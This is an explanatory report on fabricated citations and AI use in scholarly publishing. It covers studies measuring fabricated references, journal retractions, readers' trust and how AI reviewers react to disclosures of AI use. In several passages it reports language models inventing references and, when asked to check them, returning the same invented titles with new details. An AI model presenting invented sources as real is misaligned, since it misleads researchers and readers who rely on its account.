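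Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the original statement within a week. Both responses criticize it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, so they can build on machine-generated proofs too. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they wasted an opportunity. He writes that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing results, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at it.

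Doğan's criticism also applies to priority. A race to publish makes sense only if the first to finish gets most of the credit, and mathematicians set up that reward themselves. But neither critic defends missing citations, and the medallists' complaint about haste fits the events of that week. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents finished it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted weeks to make their own proofs readable, but they published first instead. Buckmaster apologised for a write-up of the Euler result that he said "can only be described as AI slop".

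## Fabricated references and retractions in journals

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, whereas the disputes over credit for AI-generated mathematics mostly concern sources that a paper fails to name. Confirming that a reference is fabricated seldom takes an expert, so researchers have been able to look for them in millions of papers. Journals are much slower to act, because an editor first has to decide whether readers can still trust the rest of the paper.

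### How a language model invents a citation

A language model writes a reference as it writes any other text, one short piece at a time, choosing pieces that are likely to follow the earlier ones. If thousands of papers cite a work, the model has usually learned its reference almost word for word. For an obscure work, it may have learned only the authors' names, the journal and words common in the field's titles. It can still produce a complete reference by combining them.

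*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines a reference that GPT-4o fabricated in an experiment. It cites a 2022 review of single-session treatments in mental health that does not exist. The listed first author does work on that subject and has published with both of the listed co-authors. The volume and page numbers are plausible for that year, and the DOI, an article's permanent identifier, begins like the journal's real ones.

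In that experiment, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references, of which nearly 20% were fabricated. Of the rest, 45% had errors in their details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that 6% of references were fabricated for major depression, but 28% to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the explanation above, since a model has learned fewer real references on a little-studied subject.

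Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic documents. They found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while looser instructions produced more unsupported claims. Asking a model to check its own references may not help. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT, when asked again, returned the same invented titles with different years and identifiers.

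Authors who use AI can end up with a fabricated reference even if they didn't ask for sources. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, had a chatbot polish the prose of a commentary, and it added a reference to a paper that did not exist. Topaz knew the risk and checked the citations but missed the fake one, which the journal's editor found, according to an interview in National Business Daily (2026). The organisers of NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that fabricated references may also appear when an author gives a model a partial description of a real paper and asks for a formatted entry.

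Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study that repeated the prompts behind 50 known quirks of language models on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The latest models almost never invented references. Journals will still publish references invented by older models for a while, because papers take months to appear and many authors do not use the latest model.

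### Why referees miss fabricated references

Referees can easily miss fabricated references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined papers from three computational linguistics conferences, where the median paper has 39 references. At two minutes each, a referee would need well over an hour to look them all up. In about two thirds of the papers with a fabricated reference, their software found only one or two suspicious entries in an otherwise sound list. Only a referee who knows the literature on that exact point is likely to notice them.

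Fabricated references tend to credit researchers the referee has heard of, which makes the references more convincing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, matched the author names in untraceable references to real researchers where they could. These researchers had published 68.8% more papers than those credited in comparable genuine references.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many fabricated references get past each check. About 79% of those in arXiv submissions pass moderation, which was never designed to audit reference lists. They then compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing untraceable references with the published journal versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. A journal's prestige gives limited protection. The top tenth of biomedical journals had a lower rate and the bottom tenth a higher one, with no clear trend in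 between.

Researchers who are falsely cited are often better placed than referees to spot the problem, though there is nobody to alert if an AI model has invented the authors too. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who hunts for fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited him. The reference resembled one of his preprints but presented it as an article in *Nature*. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars who had been falsely cited.

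If a mathematical proof takes a lemma from a fabricated reference, it has a gap at that point, even if the other steps are sound. Less is known about how common fabricated references are in mathematics than in other fields, because the method Zhao and colleagues used may, by their own account, miss them in heavily mathematical papers.

### Invented works and garbled details

Many faulty references are garbled versions of real ones, while others are entirely made up. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list examples of both kinds in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They work for GPTZero, which sells software for finding faulty references.

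| What is wrong | Example from a NeurIPS 2025 paper | Can a reader find the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matches a real work | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" with a false DOI | No |
| Real authors, invented title | An article on the Poisson equation by two mathematicians who often wrote about it together | Perhaps a related paper |
| Real title, invented authors | A paper on a web-browsing agent by "John Doe and Jane Smith" | Usually, by searching for the title |
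| Real work, some details wrong | A paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference | Yes |

Only the first two rows fit the strict meaning of a fabricated reference, but researchers' definitions vary. Topaz's team and Zhao's team count a reference as fabricated only if they cannot trace its title. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts references to real works with seriously wrong author lists.

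The number of fabricated references a study reports depends heavily on what it counts as fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) flagged 464 suspicious references in computing education papers but confirmed only 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. Those 30 include a real title with entirely wrong authors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) audited 50 survey papers about AI and judged 13 references to be fabricated. Only four of the 13 seemed to cite works that did not exist, while the others mixed real works with invented details.

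Fabricated references are older than ChatGPT. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traced citations of one non-existent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so even a careful author can copy a non-existent work from a database that most researchers trust. One fabricated reference therefore does not prove that the citing author used AI.

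None of these studies counts cases where a real paper is cited for a claim it doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues think this error is more common than invented titles and much harder to detect, because somebody has to read the cited paper.

### Where the figure of one paper in 277 comes from

News reports often state that one biomedical paper in 277 contains a fabricated reference. The figure comes from *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet* that covers 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026.

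Their program checked every reference with a PubMed identifier, the number that the US National Library of Medicine gives to an indexed article. It compared the title in the reference with the title recorded under that number. Filters, including an AI model, then removed harmless mismatches such as shortened titles. The program searched four databases for each remaining title and classified the reference as fabricated if none contained it. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

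| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) helped spread the figure, but its headline is slightly too broad. The sample came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a full-text archive that lacks many of the papers PubMed indexes. The figure also covers only seven weeks.

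Three reviewers checked 500 entries and found that the program's verdicts were right 91% of the time. Correcting for the errors would change the figure to roughly one in 300. The fabricated references that the program missed matter much more. It skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and Practical Neurology notes that the team did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed among the rest.

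Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that Topaz and colleagues' search missed many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues counted references whose titles they could not trace, then subtracted the share that was untraceable before ChatGPT. They estimate that PubMed Central gained about 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Their method might count too many, for instance if authors have begun to cite more works that databases do not cover. It also cannot identify which references are fabricated.

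A manual check also points to a higher rate. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature* and the company Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, across all subjects, from five large publishers. Software ranked them by risk, and journalists examined the 100 most suspicious. They found that 65 cited at least one non-existent work, confirmed that 22 cited only real works, and could not settle the other 13. Even if none of the unexamined papers had a fabricated reference, the rate would be about one in 60, so one in 277 is better treated as a minimum.

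| Study | Papers examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers | Titles in no database, for references with a PubMed identifier | 1 paper in 458 in 2025 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four collections | Rise in untraceable titles since ChatGPT | In August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science server |
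| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 publications from 2025 | Non-existent works confirmed by hand | At least 65 publications (1.6%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers | References confirmed as fabricated by hand | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 | Two or more likely fabrications, including wrong author lists | About 1 paper in 20 |

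Zhao and colleagues estimate that their four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, and found them spread thinly over many papers. Review articles are a particular concern because authors often use AI to summarise literature and doctors' guidelines rely on reviews. Topaz told National Business Daily that reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles.

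These studies give much stronger evidence that AI caused the overall rise than that it caused any particular error. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have been reaching print, and research areas with more AI-written text had more untraceable references. But *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that the *Lancet* letter does not attribute every case to a language model. Paper mills and deliberate manipulation may account for some.

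### NeurIPS and ICLR

GPTZero's staff scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and published 100 references they had confirmed as faulty. Their page lists the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, about 1.1% either way. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 53 and finds that 49 of them had only one or two such references, and one had 13.

Russinovich and colleagues' estimate of one paper in 20 would mean about 240 of those 4,841 papers. Their automated count covers every likely case, whereas GPTZero listed only previously unreported cases that it had confirmed. The true figure may well be closer to the higher estimate, although their count includes references to real papers with badly wrong author lists.

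GPTZero found 50 fabricated references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, and the conference then hired the company to check submissions. According to Naddaf and Quill, it screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to examine. About 1,000 submissions, roughly one in 20, contained a flagged reference. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication but would not say how many there were, so one in 20 cannot be treated as the rate of fabrication.

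### From complaint to retraction

When a fabricated reference turns up in a published paper, the journal usually follows the order of steps in COPE's general advice to editors.

1. A reader, a falsely cited researcher or the publisher's own software reports the problem. Some readers post it on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers.
2. The editor looks for the references and asks the authors to supply a link or a copy of any that are missing.
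3. The authors provide the works, explain the error, ask for a retraction or fail to answer.
4. If the editor suspects misconduct, the journal asks the authors' institution to investigate. It may publish an expression of concern in the meantime.
5. The editor decides between no action, a correction and a retraction. If the paper itself contains enough evidence, the editor need not wait for the institution.
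6. The journal publishes a notice that says who is retracting the paper and why, links it to the article and marks the article as retracted. The text normally stays readable.

The second step is unusually easy for fabricated references. An editor who suspects false data may need laboratory records, but authors who have read a cited paper can normally send a copy the same day.

The publisher sometimes has to make the decision, because editors can hardly judge their own article. In May 2026 Taylor & Francis's *Journal of Further and Higher Education* printed an opinion piece on academic freedom by its two coeditors and its deputy editor. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of the piece's 31 references were to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher was investigating by September, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor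 editorial with fake references* (2026).

Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher retracted the piece after the editors could not explain how the references had got there. The decision was reasonable even without proof that anyone had used AI, because authors accept a duty to explain their work when they sign it.

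Institutions can take action against researchers that journals cannot. In December 2025 a Springer Nature journal retracted a study of 40 years of falling fertility in Hong Kong because AI had invented some of its references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the corresponding author, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, had asked for the retraction. The professor gave up the post of associate dean and other research duties, and the university said it would deal with the first author, a doctoral student, under its disciplinary rules.

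### Whom the notices hold responsible

The most informative recent notice is from *PNAS*. In July 2026 the journal retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain because it contained references that nobody could verify. Most of its dozen or so references did not appear in public databases. The authors acknowledged that they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. An ordinary program could have looked up the identifiers, but Copilot apparently produced text that resembled the correct references.

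The commentary also had a figure made with generative AI, which the journal prohibits unless the software is the subject of the research. The notice names the tool but holds the authors fully responsible for checking its output.

*The Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a US high school student's paper about biased algorithms. The student had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references. The retraction notice also mentions evidence of manipulated peer review, which would help explain how the paper got into a leading journal. The journal declined to give details, so readers cannot tell who else was at fault.

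| Retracted article | Published | Retracted | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility in Hong Kong | October 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 2 months |
| Academic freedom editorial | May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 months |
| Biased algorithms in medicine | September 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 8 months |
| Immune tissue in the ageing brain | 29 September 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 9 months |

Whether a notice can name AI depends largely on what the authors admit. *PNAS* could name Copilot because the authors described what they had done. If authors deny using AI or do not reply, the journal can safely say only that it could not find the references.

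The delays in the table are short by past standards. In 2013 Steen, Casadevall and Fang found an average delay of about 33 months for some 2,000 retracted biomedical papers. But recent cases make delays look shorter than they are, because a paper published in 2025 that will take three years to retract is not yet on any list.

Retractions have become more common, and journals issued more than 10,000 in 2023, a record. Most came from the publisher Hindawi, which was retracting papers with compromised peer review. Very few retractions concern fabricated references. According to Topaz, 98.4% of the 2,810 papers in which the team found fabricated references had received neither a correction nor a retraction by the time of the audit, which means journals had acted on only about 45.

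### Chatbot text, false images and a robotic laboratory

Journals have also retracted papers for other traces of careless AI use. In August 2023 *Physica Scripta* published a paper on the solutions of a complicated equation that contained the phrase "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. The authors had copied it along with the chatbot's text. It went unnoticed during two months of peer review, and Cabanac later spotted it. The authors confirmed that they had used ChatGPT to help write the paper, and the publisher decided to retract it because they had not declared this. The phrase did not establish whether the mathematics was wrong.

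In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article that openly credited the image generator Midjourney for its figures, which included a rat with impossibly large genitals and labels that were not words. Readers mocked it online, and the journal retracted it three days after publication. The publisher said that a referee had objected to the figures and that the authors had not responded. Disclosing the use of AI did little good because nobody corrected the obvious errors before publication.

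In these cases, a reader could recognise the fault without repeating any research. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was a harder case because the dispute was about its main scientific claim. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days and described them as novel. The team had used calculations to select compounds that ought to be stable. AI models proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Software then compared each product's X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target.

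A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the evidence and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They criticised the software's analysis of the X-ray patterns. Their more basic objection was that the calculations assumed each metal in a two-metal crystal occupied its own fixed positions. In a real sample the metals may be mixed at random, and the ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. The critics thought the robots had probably made a known, disordered compound in about two thirds of the claimed successes.

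Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That defence is fair for the robots, which did make the samples, but it gives less support to the word "novel", which depended on the analysis. The usual reasons for a retraction also fit this dispute badly, because nobody had invented data and specialists disagreed about what the data showed. The critics published their analysis in another journal, *PRX Energy*. A critique published elsewhere does not change the original article, so a reader who finds only the original can easily miss it.

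### When a correction is enough

Cabanac believes a paper with fabricated references does not belong in the literature, and compares it to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". He wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly and then decide whether to correct or retract. Two months after he reported the false reference in the dental paper, the journal issued a correction that replaced the reference with his preprint. A co-author told *Nature* that the false reference came from a ChatGPT suggestion and had not affected the conclusions.

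Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, would correct a paper with fabricated references if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. More often, he says, such references reflect wider problems with the content. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University thinks a journal must at least publish a correction, even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI. Sakai and colleagues warn against immediate penalties, because authors may have copied the fabricated reference from a database or reference manager.

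The disagreement is about how much a fabricated reference should reduce an editor's trust in the unchecked parts of a paper. arXiv treats one as a reason to distrust the whole paper. A journal has less excuse for a fixed rule, because it has already refereed the paper and can question its authors. One false entry among 60, attached to a background remark, is weak evidence against an experiment. But Topaz describes a cancer paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, which makes it hard to believe that its authors had read the literature they discussed.

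How a paper uses its fabricated references matters as much as how many it has. If a systematic review includes a trial that never took place, its totals are wrong and the authors have to redo the analysis. If a mathematician cites a non-existent paper for a lemma, a correction can repair the proof as long as someone proves the lemma or finds a real source. The editor should therefore ask for both the missing work and the evidence for the sentence that cites it.

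Editors are stricter with unpublished manuscripts. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references and does not let those authors resubmit the work. Springer Nature withdraws such submissions from consideration, but Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision instead if the errors do not affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct.

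### Checking references before publication

Russinovich and colleagues used an automated check to scan one conference's papers, at about four cents per paper. At that price, scanning the roughly seven million scholarly works published in 2025 would have cost about $280,000. People would still have to check the results, which would cost far more.

An editor could use that time well by following the method of Sakai and colleagues, who used software to flag references whose titles it could not match and then checked every flagged paper by hand.

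| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

A paper with four flagged references deserves an immediate query to its authors. A single flag is usually a formatting problem, but an editor who ignored single flags would have missed 123 of the 295 affected papers. Asking authors for a link to every flagged reference before review would be more efficient, since they can find a real source fastest.

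Some publishers already screen submissions for fabricated references. The *Science* journals use automated tools, and a spokesperson told the news site STAT that they had found none in their published papers. The head of Grounded AI says its software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch many of them. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that 85% of fabricated references in preprints remain in the journal version. Authors may correct their reference lists before posting a preprint, or the pilot programmes may involve journals that attract worse submissions. Grounded AI also has a commercial interest in showing that screening works.

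### How errors outlive a retraction

A retraction notice applies to the journal's version of a paper. If a journal retracts a paper, the arXiv preprint stays available until its authors withdraw it, and a reader who downloaded the preprint might never see the notice. Readers who use copies on personal websites or in reference managers may also miss it.

Researchers also keep citing retracted work, usually without mentioning the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider examined more than 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the researchers had probably saved the article years earlier and had no reason to look at the journal's page again.

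A fabricated reference can spread even though there is no article to retract. Once it appears in a published reference list, Google Scholar may create an entry for it, which other authors can find and copy. Correcting the first paper does not remove those copies. Zhao and colleagues report that the number of Google Scholar entries with no real publication behind them has grown steeply since 2024. These entries also weaken the checks described above, because a tool that accepts a Google Scholar entry as proof that a publication exists will pass the false reference.

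Chatbots can also repeat retracted findings. Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers drew on retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The sample is small and the model is old, but a patient who asks about a scan is unlikely to check whether the sources have been retracted.

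In a larger test, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked a smaller version of the same model to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had attracted serious concerns, 30 times each. The result was worse, with none of the 6,510 reports mentioning a retraction or any other such concern. A model trained on a paper's text before the retraction has no record of the later notice. Current chatbots can search the web for the notice, but they will find it only if they check the journal's page. A chatbot that finds the preprint first may find no warning there.

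## Effects on trust in the research literature

Few readers look up a paper's references or rerun its analysis. Most decide how much to rely on it from what they can see quickly, such as the writing, the authors' names and the journal. They can lose trust in papers that are as reliable as before, or fail to notice that papers have become less reliable, so trust and reliability need separate evidence.

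### Why good writing used to count as evidence

Writing a clear, correctly formatted paper used to take weeks, and it was easier for authors who understood their subject. Readers could therefore infer something about the work from the quality of the writing. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because people with little to offer find it too hard to imitate.

Paul Ginsparg told Singh that arXiv's filter had always been closer to "career review" than to peer review. An experienced moderator could usually see at a glance whether an author knew the field. Ginsparg's son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, without giving it any technical content. The chatbot produced a professional-looking paper with references in under five minutes and explained how to submit it to arXiv.

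Suppose half of all papers are sound, and a reader knows only whether a paper is well written. If *s* is the share of sound papers that are well written and *u* is the share of unsound papers that are well written, the chance that a well-written paper is sound is *s*/(*s* + *u*). The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | *s* | *u* | Chance that a well-written paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
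| Good writing takes effort | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Nearly everyone uses AI to polish | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Authors of weak papers use AI more | 70% | 90% | 44% |

Half the papers are sound in every row, so the science has not become worse. In the second row, good writing is almost useless for judging whether a paper is sound. In the third, well-written papers are less likely to be sound than badly written ones, a reversal that Ginsparg also thought possible.

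### Has the link between writing and quality weakened?

Ginsparg is a co-author of the largest test, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024, and used word frequencies in the abstracts to identify probable AI assistance. They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score, in which a lower number means harder text:

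$$206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Raising the average word length from 1.8 to 1.9 syllables lowers the score by about 8.5 points, even if the meaning stays the same.

The team checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The pattern held on all three servers and in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference.

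This is good evidence that complex prose has become a worse guide to how referees will judge a paper. It is weaker evidence about scientific quality, because referees may have disliked text that sounded like a chatbot. Authors with weaker papers may also have chosen to use AI more, as the data from *Organization Science* suggested.

Complexity is also a poor measure of writing quality. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that clearer writing was associated with a higher chance of acceptance. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tracks more than 600,000 abstracts and finds that words have become longer and readability scores lower since 2022, though translation tools and changing conventions may have contributed.

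Referees who read whole papers do not seem easily fooled. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared reviews of ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers who showed no sign of using AI gave AI-assisted papers an average score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers, and rated even their presentation lower, at 2.30 compared with 2.61. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient, especially towards weak papers.

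The loss therefore mainly affects people who only have time to skim, such as moderators and editors. Having a language model skim for them may not help. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) reports that in several biomedical and technical subjects, ChatGPT gave higher quality scores to articles with more complex abstracts, although these articles were generally not cited more.

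*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI-assisted writing is "not simply a marker of lower-quality" scholarship, but cautions that its results do not prove that the science is better.

### What researchers say they trust

Large surveys have mostly asked researchers about peer review, AI tools and disclosure, and have seldom asked whether they trust a paper written with AI. infoDOCKET summarises a survey by the publisher Elsevier. Knowledgespeak and Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* report on one by the publisher Wiley. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) gives the questions Oxford University Press asked. *Impact of an AI workshop on knowledge and attitudes toward AI* includes the most direct question about trust, which was put to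 a tiny sample of surgeons at a congress.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, 2025 | About 3,000 researchers | Whether peer-reviewed research is trustworthy | 74% said it was |
| Wiley, August 2025 | 2,430 researchers | Concern about inaccurate AI output | 64%, up from 51% a year earlier |
| Oxford University Press, 2026 | 1,119 recent journal authors | Whether the journal asked them "to attest to whether AI was used" | 42% yes, 40% no, 18% not sure |
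| Surgeons at a congress | 39 | How often they trust AI-generated scientific content without verification | 30 answered rarely or never |

Elsevier's 74% was measured only once, so it cannot show whether trust has risen or fallen. Wiley's figures show a change in attitudes to AI tools rather than in trust in the literature. The share of researchers using AI rose from 57% to 84% over the same period, even as their concern about it grew. Many may have become more worried because they had seen the mistakes for themselves.

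Researchers agree more about disclosure than about AI itself. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026) surveyed 4,003 researchers in the United States in late 2025. It found deep divisions over AI but describes disclosure as "a shared ethical baseline".

Nobody appears to have run a large survey of public trust in AI-assisted papers. The nearest evidence is *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries that used blog posts about research. Participants who knew that a text was AI-generated did not distrust it. Readers have to take much less on trust in a blog post than in a clinical trial, so the result may not apply to papers.

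### How readers react to disclosure

Outside science, people usually trust someone less after that person admits using AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises work by Schilke and Reimann, who found this in 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Trust fell even when participants already suspected AI use.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 69 people who had a background in machine learning, most of them with doctorates. Each read abstracts in three versions: the authors' original, the original edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. About half the readers knew which version they had, and the others had to guess. They guessed correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce.

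Readers rated statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the estimated average for trust.

| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Original, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The sample is too small to rank the versions confidently, and the model was small by current standards. Readers who knew an abstract's origin trusted the original and edited versions more, but knowing made almost no difference for the generated ones. Readers who have to guess may be slightly suspicious of everything. If so, a plain statement that AI only edited the text could help an author.

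No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human referee's rating. The closest study is *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), in which researchers edited AI-written abstracts and reviewers judged the results. Reviewers accepted 77% of the abstracts when the researcher editing them knew that AI had written them, and 71% when the researcher did not. That difference could be due to chance, and it concerns what the editing researchers knew, not what the reviewers knew.

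*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested by experiment how statements about AI use affect AI reviewers' ratings. It changed only the required section on AI use in 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, and six AI systems then produced 23,652 reviews. The table shows how much each statement changed the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The systems gave these ratings without first writing a review.

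| Reviewer | AI polished the writing | An AI agent planned and ran the experiments | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Disclosing AI help with writing did not measurably lower a paper's score, and neither did disclosing help with code or research for the systems tested on those statements. The penalty for disclosing the use of an agent was statistically significant for Jev, Sonnet and Argon. Every system gave a lower score to a paper when the disclosure said AI had written all of it. That was also the only disclosure of AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility for the content, which may explain part of the penalty.

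### The incentive to say less

Small penalties can matter when many papers are close to the cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's rating. For the three systems with a significant penalty, the share of otherwise accepted papers that were rejected was 13 to 18 percentage points higher when the use of an agent was disclosed than with a second review alone. When Sonnet and Argon wrote a full review first, the difference was 10 and 8 points, respectively.

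Suppose a paper has an 80% chance of acceptance if its authors report no AI use, and 67% if they disclose that an AI agent ran the experiments. If the conference rejects every paper whose authors it catches lying, lying still improves the odds of acceptance unless the chance of being caught is above about 16%. Authors may have other reasons to be honest, but the rule gives them little incentive to disclose AI use.

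Researchers can often hide how much they used AI without lying, by disclosing it vaguely. Leysen and colleagues found disclosures saying that AI helped to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean anything from correcting commas to drafting the results.

Stigma is only one possible reason that researchers do not disclose AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) reports that only about one in 40 papers suspected of using AI writing tools disclosed it, and that the researchers who did the count suggested stigma as an explanation. Luckhurst's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors in the Oxford University Press survey did not acknowledge the full extent of their use. But 40% of recent authors in that survey said the journal had not asked. *Expectations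 and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers in which some did not disclose because they considered their use appropriate or normal.

A compulsory section removes some of these reasons. At ICLR 2026, 64% of submissions included a statement on AI use. The conference made the section mandatory for 2027, and Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements and found none in which the authors denied using AI. If everyone discloses and loses the same number of points, the ranking doesn't change, but in the experiment some papers lost more than others.

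Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect the statements but consider hiding them from AI reviewers that give ratings. Hiding them makes sense for ratings, because the AI reviewers marked papers down without checking any code or data. Referees who check proofs should still see the statements.

### Could trust become better founded?

Mark Hahnel, founder of the research repository Figshare, accepts that repositories are under strain but does not think more publishing is bad in itself. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) says readers should be able to see the status of every contribution, and authors should run AI checks before they ask other people to look at their work. In *Researchers have their say on what research integrity means*, Evans (2026) reports for Elsevier that many researchers share some of this optimism, expecting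 AI to work within the systems that protect trust and even to strengthen them.

The best argument for this view is that a reader can repeat a check, but nobody can measure the effort behind a well-written page. In the earlier example, suppose an AI check passes 95% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. A paper that passes then has an 83% chance of being sound, slightly better than a well-written paper used to have. But researchers could keep rewording an unsound paper until it passes. If 60% of unsound papers passed this way, the chance that a passing paper is sound would fall to 61%. A machine-checked proof is much harder to exploit, as long as the formal statement matches the paper's, because rewording a paper does not make Lean accept a false theorem.

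To test whether trust is becoming better founded, researchers would need to measure errors, and most of the studies above measure something else.

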